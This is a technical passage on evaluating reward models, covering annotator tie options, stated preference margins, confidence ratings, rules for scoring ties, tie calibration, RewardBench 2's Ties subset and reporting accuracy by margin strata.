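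Alternatively, the evaluator could measure each annotator's threshold by mixing in some pairs that are equal by design, such as the rainbow-colour answers in RewardBench 2. If an annotator marks a share t of these as ties, the formula gives θ = (1 + t)/(1 − t), so an annotator who marks half of them as ties has θ = 3. With 50 such pairs the estimate is rough, since one standard error either way covers values from about 2.5 to 3.7, but it would still separate cautious annotators from decisive ones. The pairs should not look like a test, or annotators may treat them differently from the rest.

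A tie option also makes the remaining votes more reliable. At a quality gap of 1, annotators who are forced to choose favour the better response 73.1% of the time. When they can call a tie, those who still pick a winner favour the better response 78.8% of the time at θ = 2 and 83.7% at θ = 5. But this leaves fewer usable votes, because 27% of annotators call a tie at θ = 2 and 58% at θ = 5. Two test sets with the same responses can therefore have different accuracy ceilings because only one offered a tie option.

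### What happens when annotators have to break ties

Liu and colleagues also calculated what a reward model would learn if annotators who wanted to call a tie had to choose a winner. They assumed that true preferences follow the Rao-Kupper formulas and that annotators break ties with a fair coin. A Bradley-Terry model trained on unlimited data of this kind would learn the gap

learned gap = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) × exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ × exp(−d))]

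The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned gap is too small.

| True gap | Learned gap at θ = 2 | Learned gap at θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 2.15 |

The learned gap never falls short by more than log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.22 at θ = 2 and 0.96 at θ = 5. As a proportion of the gap, the shortfall is largest near zero, where it is the square of the tie rate for equal responses, or one ninth at θ = 2 and four ninths at θ = 5.

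This error does not reverse any ranking, so it does not affect the pairwise accuracy of a model that has learned these gaps exactly. It does mislead an evaluator who uses the score gap to judge how close two responses are, because every pair looks closer than it is. The formula is also only approximate for a model that gives each response a single score. If three responses lie 1 apart and θ = 2, the formula gives each neighbouring pair a gap of 0.90 and the outer pair a gap of 1.83. No three scores can produce these gaps, because the outer gap would have to equal the sum of the other two.

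The result depends heavily on the assumption that annotators choose at random when they would have called a tie. If they instead follow the faint difference they perceive, they pick A whenever the perceived gap is above zero, so the probability of choosing A is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability and the learned gap is correct. Real annotators probably fall somewhere between these two behaviors. Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a model trained with ties recovered the true gaps more accurately than one trained on forced choices. But the simulation assigned winners to tied pairs at random, so it cannot test the assumption. They acknowledge that they had no human labels with ties.

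An evaluator can test whether forced choices on close pairs contain useful information by asking in two steps. The form first offers A, B or a tie, and anyone who chooses a tie then says which response they would pick if they had to. If these forced choices match other annotators' preferences about half the time, they are guesses. A clearly higher rate would mean that they contain information that a simple tie option loses. The two-step form records both the tie and which response the annotator leans towards, and it adds only one click on close pairs.

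### Does a stated margin predict a reproducible label?

If stated margins are informative, a second annotator should be more likely to confirm a "much better" label than a "slightly better" one. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3 in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. For each pair, they held out one annotator's vote, averaged the other annotators' stated margins, and checked whether the held-out vote favored the same response as that average.

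| Average stated margin of the other annotators | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

These results support stated margins, and the reliability of "slightly better" labels, less strongly than they appear to. Khorasani and colleagues counted a held-out vote only if all the remaining annotators agreed on the winner, which selects the clearer pairs and so inflates agreement. Suppose half the pairs in a test set have a label reliability of 0.95 and half 0.55. Two annotators will agree on 70.5% of these pairs. If the evaluator counts a vote only when two other annotators agree with each other, the rate rises to 79.1%, although no votes have changed. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge the condition and warn that the 100% figures do not mean that annotators always agree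 at those margins.

HelpSteer3's own filter is a bigger problem, and HelpSteer3 does not discuss its effect on the audit. As in HelpSteer2, the dataset keeps the three most similar votes and drops any pair on which those votes are more than 2 points apart. Suppose one annotator is held out and the other two prefer A by an average of more than 1.5. At least one of those two must have given a 2 or a 3. A held-out vote for B would be −1 or lower, so the votes would be at least 3 points apart and the filter would have removed the pair. The held-out annotator therefore could not disagree in the middle and high groups, so agreement there was guaranteed to be 100%.

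The audit's numbers confirm this. It counted 7,165 votes from 2,467 pairs. If every pair has three votes, 2,349 pairs must have been unanimous, with all three votes counted, and 118 must have split two to one, with only the dissenter's vote counted. All 118 disagreements fall in the low group, and 118 out of 3,236 votes leaves exactly 96.35% agreement. Khorasani and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 4.3 points for the difference between the high and low groups. The interval allows for sampling error but not for the filter, which would have produced a difference even if stated margins were uninformative.

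The filter inflates other measures of agreement too. In HelpSteer2, agreement among the raw votes was 0.489, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar votes and dropped pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after they removed pairs whose votes averaged zero. Part of that increase is automatic, because discarding the votes that differ most raises agreement among the rest. If a test uses single, unfiltered labels, its accuracy ceiling needs to be estimated from the agreement rate of the raw votes, because filtered votes would set it too high.

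In HelpSteer2, annotators' stated preference margins correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. The same annotators gave those ratings just before stating their preferences, so the correlation mostly shows that they were consistent with themselves.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compared stated margins with two other signals of preference strength. Its method sorts comparisons by their apparent strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences wider score gaps. The researchers trained models on MultiPref with different signals and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 over 30 training runs.

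Training with agreement among each pair's four annotators as a signal raised accuracy by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated margins, which had only two levels ("slight" and "clear"), added 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Response time was tested on the theory that people decide faster when they have a strong preference, but it did poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that annotators spent much of the recorded time on other parts of the form, such as written justifications.

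These results favour agreement over stated margins, but the comparison was uneven. The agreement signal pools four people's votes, while a stated margin is one person's judgement on a two-level scale. Averaging the stated margins of all four annotators might narrow the difference. The experiment also measured how useful each signal was for training, which is only indirect evidence about whether a second annotator would confirm a label. Still, a second annotator looks like a better choice than a longer scale for an evaluator who can add only one of them.

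A direct test would use raw votes from two annotators per pair, unfiltered by agreement. The evaluator would group the pairs by the first annotator's stated margin and count how often the second picks the same winner. With 400 pairs in a group and agreement near 70%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. The evaluator could also use each group's agreement rate to calculate the range of possible accuracy ceilings. Accuracy rose with the stated margin on Meta's safety test, which gives reason to expect a real difference between groups.

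### Confidence ratings

A confidence rating measures how sure the annotator is, which may not match how much better the winner is. For example, if two essays are identical except for a typo in one, an annotator can be certain that the clean one is slightly better. If two long proofs reach opposite conclusions, an annotator who can't follow the algebra may suspect that one is far better without being sure which. The annotator can't record that second judgment well on a single scale from "slightly better" to "much better". Meta's lowest rating, "negligibly better / unsure", covers both negligible differences and uncertainty about which response is better.

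CMI-RewardBench nominally collected confidence as a separate rating. Its 31 annotators compared 4,027 pairs of music clips. For each pair, they chose the more musical clip and the one that followed the instructions better, and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. But the guidelines for musicality defined confidence as the perceived "quality gap", so that score is effectively a stated margin. For instructions, a 5 meant that one clip met all the key requirements and the other failed. A 1 could mean that the clips were indistinguishable or that the request was ambiguous, and an evaluator cannot tell which the annotator meant.

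Annotators were less confident when they preferred one clip for musicality and the other for following instructions. Their average confidence was 3.31 for the musicality choice and 3.17 for the instruction-following choice, compared with 3.73 and 3.67 when they preferred the same clip for both. This suggests that confidence scores fall when a comparison involves a difficult trade-off, but an evaluator can't tell from them whether a different person would be more likely to reverse a low-confidence label.

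Ma and colleagues collected new labels for all 500 test pairs, and these matched the original musicality labels 75.2% of the time. Their best reward model scored 78.2%. They take the similarity of the two figures as a sign that the model had not overfitted to noise. If the two rounds of labels were independent and came from similar annotators, though, 75.2% agreement implies an accuracy ceiling between 75.2% and 85.5%. The model may already be at the ceiling or still have about 7 points to gain. Splitting the agreement rate by the original annotator's confidence would narrow that range and also test the confidence scores.

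For a new test set, the form should include "How much better is it?" and "How sure are you?" as separate questions, with examples in which the answers differ. If two questions take too long, the evaluator could collect the stated margin on every pair, because it is easier to define, and confidence ratings only on tasks where annotators may lack the knowledge to judge, such as proofs, code or medical advice.

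### What to store for each pair

An evaluator should keep every individual vote, even if the published benchmark uses one combined label. This invented record shows four votes on one pair.

| Annotator | Shown first | Vote | Lean if tied | Stated margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | – | Slightly better | 2 |
| 2 | B | B | – | Slightly better | 3 |
| 3 | A | Tie | A | – | 4 |
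| 4 | B | A | – | Much better | 5 |

Suppose the evaluator counts the third annotator's lean as a slight preference for A and then applies the HelpSteer rule. The three most similar votes, two for B and the lean towards A, average one third of a point in favour of B. This rounds to zero, so the combined label is a tie. The rule discards the fourth vote as an outlier. If only that annotator noticed that B recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the combined label does not reflect the most important fact about the pair.

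Each vote needs an annotator identifier, which can be a code that protects the person's identity. With it, the evaluator can estimate individual tie thresholds, see who overuses "much better", and check whether a few people labelled most of the close pairs. The evaluator should also record the annotator's company or group and the version of the guidelines they followed, since either could shift the whole scale. "Neither response is valid" needs its own label, because two useless answers are a different finding from two equally good ones.

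Response time is easy to record, but worth analysing only if the form times the choice separately from the other questions. Writing reasons takes annotators extra time and is most useful on pairs where votes conflict, because the reasons can show whether someone found an error or preferred a shorter answer. If the evaluator removes or combines votes, the dataset should keep the original votes and state the rule used, so that other people can apply a different rule and calculate agreement from the unfiltered data.

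## Scoring ties between two responses

An annotator can prefer either response or call the pair a tie. A reward model sometimes ties too, by giving both responses exactly the same score. Pairwise accuracy is defined only for pairs with a labelled winner, so it can't score pairs that annotators called ties. If the model ties on a pair with a labelled winner, the formula counts an error because the chosen response did not score higher than the rejected one. Many evaluators use other rules, and the choice of rule can change which of two models ranks higher.

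In this invented example, a test set has 200 pairs, and annotators called 40 of them ties. A reward model that gives only whole-number scores from 1 to 10 produces these verdicts.

| Human verdict | Model picks A | Model picks B | Model ties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Tie | 6 | 6 | 28 | 40 |

Of the 160 pairs with a human winner, the model picks the winner in 102, picks the loser in 18 and ties on 40. It also ties on 28 of the 40 pairs that humans judged to be ties. Suppose a second model gives scores with many decimal places and never ties, even when humans do. It picks the winner in 123 of the 160 pairs and the loser in 37.

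| Rule | Calculation for the whole-number model | Whole-number model | Decimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop human ties and model ties | 102 / 120 | 85.0% | 76.9% |
| Drop human ties, count model ties as wrong | 102 / 160 | 63.8% | 76.9% |
| Drop human ties, give model ties half credit | (102 + 20) / 160 | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Keep all pairs and score all three verdicts | (102 + 28) / 200 | 65.0% | 61.5% |

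The whole-number model wins by 8 points under the first rule, loses by 13 under the second, and is about even under the third. It also wins when correctly predicted ties count toward the score.

Dropping model ties is the hardest of these rules to defend, because it tests the two models on different pairs. Suppose the decimal model also gets 102 right out of the 120 pairs that the whole-number model did not tie. It would then have 21 right out of the other 40, which is close to guessing. The two models would be equally accurate on the 120 pairs, and the whole-number model would lead only because its score leaves out the 40 harder ones. An evaluator who wants to drop ties should compare models only on pairs that none of them tied.

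Counting model ties as wrong has the opposite fault, because it penalises a tie as heavily as a choice of the worse response. A developer can then raise the score by breaking ties at random. The whole-number model would rise from 63.8% to about 76.3% this way, without any improvement in the model itself. Half credit gives the higher figure directly, since it is the expected result of random tie-breaking. It also matches best-of-n selection, where a system has to choose arbitrarily between two answers tied for first place. For a plain accuracy figure, half credit is the most sensible default, as long as the evaluator also reports the tie rate.

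None of the first three rules rewards a model for recognising a near-tie. Scoring all three verdicts does reward this, but the score then depends heavily on how many pairs annotators called ties, which varies with their willingness to use that option. A model that called every pair a tie would score 20% on this test and 50% on a test where annotators called half the pairs ties.

The rule for scoring ties can change a published agreement rate by almost 20 percentage points. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), an early study of language models as judges, compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 63% of the time. Without ties, the figures were 85% and 81%. Part of the increase is automatic, because random guesses match about a third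 of the time when there are three possible verdicts and half the time when there are two. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, so the 85% excludes those pairs.

### How the rule changes a real ranking

The problem persists in *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine reward models for generated video on 8,000 pairs. Each pair contains a generated video and a worse version, made for example by cutting the original into six segments and shuffling them, or by rendering the same prompt with a weaker generator. The original is always the labelled winner, so the test has no human ties. The paper reports accuracy both with model ties counted as wrong and with model ties excluded. The last column here adds accuracy with half credit for model ties, calculated from the reported accuracies and tie rates.

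| Reward model | Tie rate | Ties wrong | Ties excluded | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% (1st) | 73.6% (1st) | 73% (1st) |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% (2nd) | 69.7% (5th) | 70% (2nd) |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% (7th) | 71.3% (2nd) | 69% (6th) |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% (8th) | 64.8% (8th) | 61% (8th) |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% (9th) | 50.7% (9th) | 50% (9th) |

Leaving out ties moves VisionReward from seventh to second and PickScore from second to fifth, although PickScore's own score does not change. When ties get half credit, the models in second through sixth place score within about a point of one another, so their order hardly matters. LiFT's score of 19.5% makes it look far worse than guessing, which would score 50%, but LiFT is right about half the time when it does not give a tie.

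VisionReward ties more often on pairs that are difficult for it. Its two published accuracies for each type of change imply that it tied on about 42% of the shuffled videos, but on only 3% of the pairs in one of the weaker-generator groups. When it didn't tie on the shuffled videos, it was right 47.4% of the time. Excluding ties therefore removes many pairs on which it would have done badly.

Once ties are excluded, the averaging method also affects the reported accuracy. VisionReward's 71.3% is the average of eight accuracies, one for each type of change. Pooling all the pairs that VisionReward decided would raise its accuracy to about 73.6%, level with VideoReward. Pooling gives less weight to the shuffled videos because so few of them remain.

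Li and colleagues use the strictest rule for their main results because people can see these differences, so a model that gives a tie has failed to order two visibly different videos. Human raters, who could also call a tie, agreed with the intended label on 347 of the 360 pairs they checked. This is a good argument against excluding ties on this test. It is a weaker argument against half credit, which also lowers the score of a model that ties on clear pairs, though ties alone can't take the score below chance.

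Most of these ties come from coarse scoring. PickScore and VideoReward each produced about 15,000 distinct scores, while LiFT produced only ten and gave 40% of the clips a score of 0.9. LiFT would give two randomly drawn clips the same score 25.8% of the time, but it tied 61.3% of the test pairs because the two clips in a pair share a prompt and most of their content. A tie rate measured on unrelated responses will therefore be too low.

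Language models that give scores in text have the same problem, but some of them have a simple remedy. Li and colleagues asked two general-purpose models to rate each clip with a digit from 0 to 9. When they used the digit the model wrote, one of the two, Qwen3-VL, tied on roughly half the pairs in samples of 200. They instead averaged all ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. A model that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 would then score 7.4, and one that puts 90% on 7 and 10% on 8 would score 7.1, although both would write "7".

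### Averaging several scores to break ties

Some judges write a critique before giving a score, and the critique can differ each time. Another way to get finer scores from these judges is to sample several critiques and average the resulting scores. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes a critique of one response and then scores it from 0.0 to 10.0. They compare two responses by scoring each separately. If the two scores are exactly equal, the comparison counts as a tie and earns half credit.

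The largest version of Song and colleagues' model tied on an average of 8.2% of pairs when it gave each response a single score. Averaging two scores per response reduced ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced them to 0.47%. Average accuracy rose from 77.2% with one score to 79.6% with two and 81.4% with eight. They describe the high initial tie rate as a key reason why averaging helps.

Fewer ties can explain only part of the improvement. Under half credit, replacing a tie with a correct choice adds half a credit, and replacing it with a wrong one subtracts half. If the benchmarks are weighted as in the accuracy figure, averaging eight scores removed ties on about 7.1% of pairs. If the model had chosen correctly on all of those pairs, accuracy would have risen by 3.6 percentage points, less than the 4.2 it gained. If it chose correctly on 80% of them, they would account for about 2 points.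 The rest must come from pairs where the model already preferred one response, presumably because averaging also reduces the random variation in each score.

The results also differ by label type. On pairs labelled by human preference, ties fell from 11.3% to 0.89%, but accuracy rose by only 1.8 points. If the whole gain came from former ties, the model chose the human winner on about 67% of them. On pairs where one answer was verifiably correct, ties fell by a similar amount and accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Many of the tied human-preference pairs may have been too close to label reliably, which would explain the smaller gain, but the experiment did not collect repeated human votes that could confirm this.

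Averaging more scores makes exact ties rarer, even between two responses of equal quality. Song and colleagues suggest that the few remaining ties are probably ambiguous cases. Averages of 7.51 and 7.53 rank one response above the other, but the difference may be noise. An evaluator who wants to test whether a model identifies near-ties therefore has to decide how small a score gap should count as a tie.

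### Tie calibration

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) presents a method for choosing that threshold, developed for machine translation, where researchers test automatic scoring systems by comparing their scores with those of human experts. Ties are common in this field. In the paper's English-to-German data, the experts gave the same score to 53% of the pairs of translations, usually because neither translation contained an error.

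An annual competition for these scoring systems had used several rules for ties. Its organisers reported rank correlations between −1 and 1, but three of their formulas are the accuracy rules from the invented example on a different scale. They counted model ties as wrong in 2010–2012 and 2017–2020, dropped them in 2013, and in effect gave them half credit in 2014–2016. All three formulas left out human ties.

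A small example from the paper shows what this misses. Human experts give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One system ties the same four translations but puts the last two in the wrong order. Another scores the six 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which separates the four translations the experts tied. If the evaluator ignores human ties, nine of the 15 possible pairs remain, and the first system gets eight right while the second gets all nine. If human ties count, the first gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and the second still gets nine.

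Deutsch and colleagues therefore score all three verdicts:

Three-way accuracy = (correct winners + correct ties) / all pairs

This formula disadvantages models with finely graded scores, because they almost never give two responses exactly the same score. Tie calibration corrects for this by treating small score gaps as ties.

1. Calculate the absolute score gap for every pair.
2. Take each observed gap as a possible threshold, ε (epsilon).
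3. For each ε, call every pair with a smaller gap a tie and leave the model's choice unchanged on the rest.
4. Calculate three-way accuracy for each ε and keep the one that gives the highest value.

In an invented test with ten pairs, annotators labeled four as ties, and the model's score gaps on these are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The model ranks four of the remaining pairs correctly, with gaps of 0.3, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.4, and the other two incorrectly, with gaps of 0.6 and 1.9. The table uses round thresholds that fall between the observed gaps.

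| ε | Pairs called ties | Correct verdicts | Precision for ties | Recall for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 of 10 | – | 0% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 6 of 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 of 10 | 75% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 6 | 7 of 10 | 67% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 7 | 6 of 10 | 57% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 100% |

Tie calibration would choose a threshold near 1.0. Precision for ties is the share of the model's predicted ties that annotators also labeled as ties, and recall is the share of the annotators' ties that the model predicted. At 1.0, the model predicts every tie the annotators labeled, but annotators preferred one response in a third of its predicted ties. At 0.25, it predicts only half of the annotators' ties, but all of its predicted ties are correct. Three-way accuracy differs by only one pair between the two thresholds, so it reflects little of this difference.

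The same two measures apply to rankings. Precision is the share of the model's choices that match a human winner, and a choice on a human tie counts against it. Recall is the share of human winners that the model picks. When ε increases from 0.25 to 1.0, ranking precision rises from 50% to 75% and ranking recall falls from 67% to 50%. An evaluator who plans to send the model's ties to human reviewers may accept a larger ε, since a false alarm gives the reviewers only some extra reading. If nobody will look at the ties, a smaller ε may be better. Deutsch and colleagues note that ε can be chosen for whichever measure matters most in use.

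In the first invented case, calibration would also put the decimal model back ahead. Suppose ε turns 50 of its choices into ties, and that humans also judged 26 of those pairs to be ties. Of the other 24, the model had ranked 15 correctly and 9 wrongly. Its three-way accuracy would rise from 61.5% to 67.0%, compared with 65.0% for the whole-number model.

The real rankings changed much more. MaTESe, a system that marks errors in a translation and adds them up, gave both translations the same score in 71.9% of the English-to-German pairs. It ranked 16th of 18 when its ties counted as wrong and fourth on three-way accuracy after calibration. Breaking its ties at random would have raised its correlation from −0.459 to about 0.15. Under the competition's 2022 correlation, it came second, ahead of Metric-X. That formula was undefined for a source sentence if a system scored all its translations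 equally, so the average covered 773 sentences for MaTESe and 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X was ahead, at 0.296 to 0.281.

Three-way accuracy should be reported with a baseline. In the same data, a dummy system that called every pair a tie scored 53.4%, and the best real system scored 60.5%. Without the baseline, a reader might think the best system was mediocre but useful, when it scored only about 7 points higher than a system that makes no judgements.

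A single threshold also describes near-ties imperfectly. If three responses score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold ε is 1.5, each neighbouring pair is a tie but the outer pair is not, so ties do not sort responses into groups of equals. The method also assumes that a gap of a given size means the same thing everywhere on the scale. For Metric-X, the threshold mostly created ties between high-scoring translations, probably because these had no errors. Deutsch and colleagues suggest first setting a separate threshold for perfect translations. A reward model might need something similar for easy prompts on which most answers are equally good.

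### Why the threshold should come from other data

If an evaluator chooses ε on the same pairs that produce the final score, the score will be too high. For example, if a model's scores are unrelated to quality and annotators chose A, B and a tie equally often, no threshold can give the model more than 33% on new pairs. But as the evaluator raises ε past each pair in the test, the number of correct verdicts randomly rises by one, falls by one or stays the same, and the evaluator keeps the ε with the highest count. With 200 pairs, the resulting score averages about 38%, and the extra 4 points or so come only from choosing ε on the test pairs.

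Deutsch and colleagues nevertheless choose ε on the test set itself. They argue that this is fair because every system gets its best threshold, and their purpose is to rank systems on one dataset. The inflation is also small at their scale. With 120,000 independent pairs, it would be about 0.2 points in the example above, though pairs that share translations are not independent. Their defence is reasonable for a large competition, but it does not apply to a reward model with a few hundred test pairs, or to anyone who wants to know how well a fixed threshold will work on new responses.

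Selecting the tie threshold ε on separate data helps only if those data resemble the test data. Deutsch and colleagues selected ε for the BLEURT-20 system on data from one year and applied it to data from another. For English to German, the two years' thresholds differed by 0.03 and accuracy changed by a relative 2%. For Chinese to English, the threshold did not transfer. They suspect this is because human ties made up 23% of the pairs in one year and 41% in the other.

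An evaluator should therefore draw both sets from the same pool of prompts, responses and annotators, choose ε on one set and report results on the other. All the pairs from one prompt belong in the same set. If there are too few pairs to divide in two, the evaluator can split them into five groups, score each group with a threshold chosen on the other four, and average the results. Each reward model needs its own ε because score scales are arbitrary. In the English-to-German data, the best thresholds ranged from 0 to 15.

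### RewardBench 2's Ties subset

Tie calibration uses ties labeled by annotators, so the chosen threshold depends on their labeling habits. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 avoids this because each of its 102 prompts, such as the rainbow question, has multiple correct answers that are equally good by design.

Malik and colleagues combine two tests. The first requires every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect one. The second requires the gap between correct and incorrect answers to be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. The gap between correct and incorrect answers can be measured as the lowest correct score minus the highest incorrect one.

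| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Green (correct) | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Violet (correct) | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gap between the groups | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Spread among correct answers | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Every correct answer scores higher | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gap exceeds spread | Yes | No | No |

Model 2 would pass an ordinary accuracy test, but the second test detects that, in reinforcement learning, Model 2 would give a language model more reward for changing "violet" to "red" than for changing "brown" to "violet".

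The test needs no threshold and does not require equal scores. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would multiply the gap and the spread by ten, so the result would not change. The test is therefore easier to apply across reward models than tie calibration, but it works only for prompts where the evaluator knows which answers are equally good.

The paper describes the final result as a weighted score but does not give the weights. Model 2 would earn 50% of the credit on this prompt if both tests counted equally, and 75% if the first test had three quarters of the weight. Readers therefore cannot tell from a published Ties score how often a model scored a wrong answer above a right one and how often it only scored one right answer far above another. Evaluators who build a similar test should report the two pass rates separately.

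Coarse scores can be an advantage here. A language model that rates every right answer 10 and every wrong one 1 has no spread among correct answers and passes both tests easily, but it fails if it gives even one wrong answer the same rating as a right one. On the benchmark's other subsets, where one of four answers is correct, Malik and colleagues found that such judges often gave several answers the same rating. They extended half credit to these cases, so a correct answer that ties for first with one other earns 0.5, with two others 0.33, and with all three 0.25.

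Models with similar averages on RewardBench 2 can have very different Ties scores. The 2025 results include these.

| Model | Average of all six subsets | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the highest average scored 9 points lower than LMUnit on Ties. The last three models in the table had averages within a point of one another, but one of them scored about 21 points higher on Ties than the other two. With 102 prompts, the standard error of a score near 80% is roughly 4 points, so a 21-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

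The Ties subset also has a large effect on the overall ranking, because it contains about 5% of the prompts but counts for a sixth of the average. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on different preference data. The best model trained on the Skywork dataset averaged 64.5, and the best trained on a combination of two datasets averaged 73.3. Their Ties scores were 56.0 and 87.6, which accounts for 5.3 of the 8.8 points between their averages. Someone choosing between these two models for best-of-n selection might give that difference too much weight, because Ties scores correlated less closely than the overall average with results in the best-of-n experiments. The researchers point out that none of the tasks in those experiments tested how a model treats equally good answers.

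## Reporting accuracy by preference margin

An evaluator can sort test pairs into groups with similar margins, called margin strata, and report accuracy for each group. This shows whether a reward model fails on clear pairs or only on close ones.

*Llama 2* (2023) reported reward model accuracy by preference margin. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, tested both on a helpfulness test set and a safety test set, and grouped the pairs by how much better annotators had rated the chosen response.

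| Test set and reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness test, helpfulness model | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness test, safety model | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety test, safety model | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Safety test, helpfulness model | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

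On the helpfulness test, the safety model trails the helpfulness model by 7 points on average, but by 16.1 points on "significantly better" pairs and only 2.5 on "unsure" ones. Both models were scored against the same labels, so label noise cannot explain the 16-point gap. The accuracy ceiling on the "significantly better" pairs must be around 80.7% or higher, because the helpfulness model reached that accuracy. The 2.5-point gap is harder to interpret, since unreliable labels shrink measured differences between models. If label reliability on the "unsure" pairs were 0.55, a 2.5-point gap in measured accuracy would mean that the helpfulness model chose the response most people preferred 25 points more often.

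The averages also depend on how many pairs fall into each group. If the safety average pools all pairs, more than half of them must have been rated "slightly better" or lower. With an even split, the safety model would have averaged at least 65.8%, above the reported average, even if annotators had rated no pair "significantly better". *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed more often on the more distinct pairs, but it doesn't give agreement rates or group sizes, so readers can't calculate ceilings or confidence intervals.

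### What to report for each stratum

The next table is an invented report on 2,000 pairs that includes the missing figures. One annotator states a margin for each pair, which decides the pair's stratum. A second annotator's vote is the label. A third votes on a random sample from each stratum, and the rate at which the second and third agree gives the range of possible ceilings.

| Stratum | Pairs | Accuracy | 95% interval | Agreement | Ceiling |
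|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 88% | 85–91% | 86% | 86–92% |
| Moderate | 700 | 71% | 68–74% | 68% | 68–80% |
| Close | 900 | 54% | 51–57% | 53% | 53–62% |
| All | 2,000 | 67% | 65–69% | 65% | 65–74% |

On clear pairs, the model is at most about 4 points below the ceiling. On moderate pairs, it could be 9 points below, so a developer should look at those first. Its 54% accuracy on close pairs may be as high as any model could score, or it may be 8 points below the ceiling. Testing more close pairs would narrow the confidence interval, but narrowing the range of possible ceilings would require more votes on each pair.

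Stratifying also narrows the range of possible ceilings for the whole test. With the pooled agreement rate of 65%, the ceiling could be as high as 77%. Averaging the upper bounds for each stratum lowers this to 74%, because it accounts for some pairs being clearer than others.

An evaluator who wants these ceilings should not also use the first annotator's vote as the label. Someone who reports a large difference on a pair is probably more reliable on that pair than the next person, for the same reason that votes become more reliable when unsure annotators can call a tie. If the first annotator is right on 95% of clear pairs and the next person on 80%, they will agree on 77%. The formula then gives a ceiling of at most 87%, but the ceiling for the first annotator's labels is 95%.

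Close strata need more pairs than clear ones for the same precision. Estimating accuracy to within 3 points either way takes about 1,060 pairs if accuracy is near 55%, but about 380 if it is near 90%. When several pairs share a prompt, the evaluator should calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts. *ReFigBench* did this with its source figures and got 70.7 to 74.1% for the judge's agreement with people, hardly wider than the 70.8 to 74.0% from the ordinary formula. The difference would be larger on a test with many similar pairs per prompt. The evaluator should also fix the boundaries between strata before anyone sees the model's results, because they may otherwise be tempted to move them until the clear group looks good.

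### Choosing a measure of margin

Stated margins are the easiest measure to collect, but they record one person's impression on one day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response on 34 of the 46 pairs they had first called "much better" (73.9%) and on 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (58.6%). The difference is in the expected direction, but its standard error is about 11 percentage points, so this experiment alone cannot show that stronger preferences were more stable.

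An evaluator can also measure the margin as the difference between separate ratings of the two responses. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that 93.4% of pairs with the strongest preferences differed by 3 or 4 points in helpfulness on a five-point scale, but only 58% of pairs with slight preferences differed by one point. Preference strength and rating difference would therefore put mostly the same pairs in the clearest stratum but would often sort the closer pairs differently.

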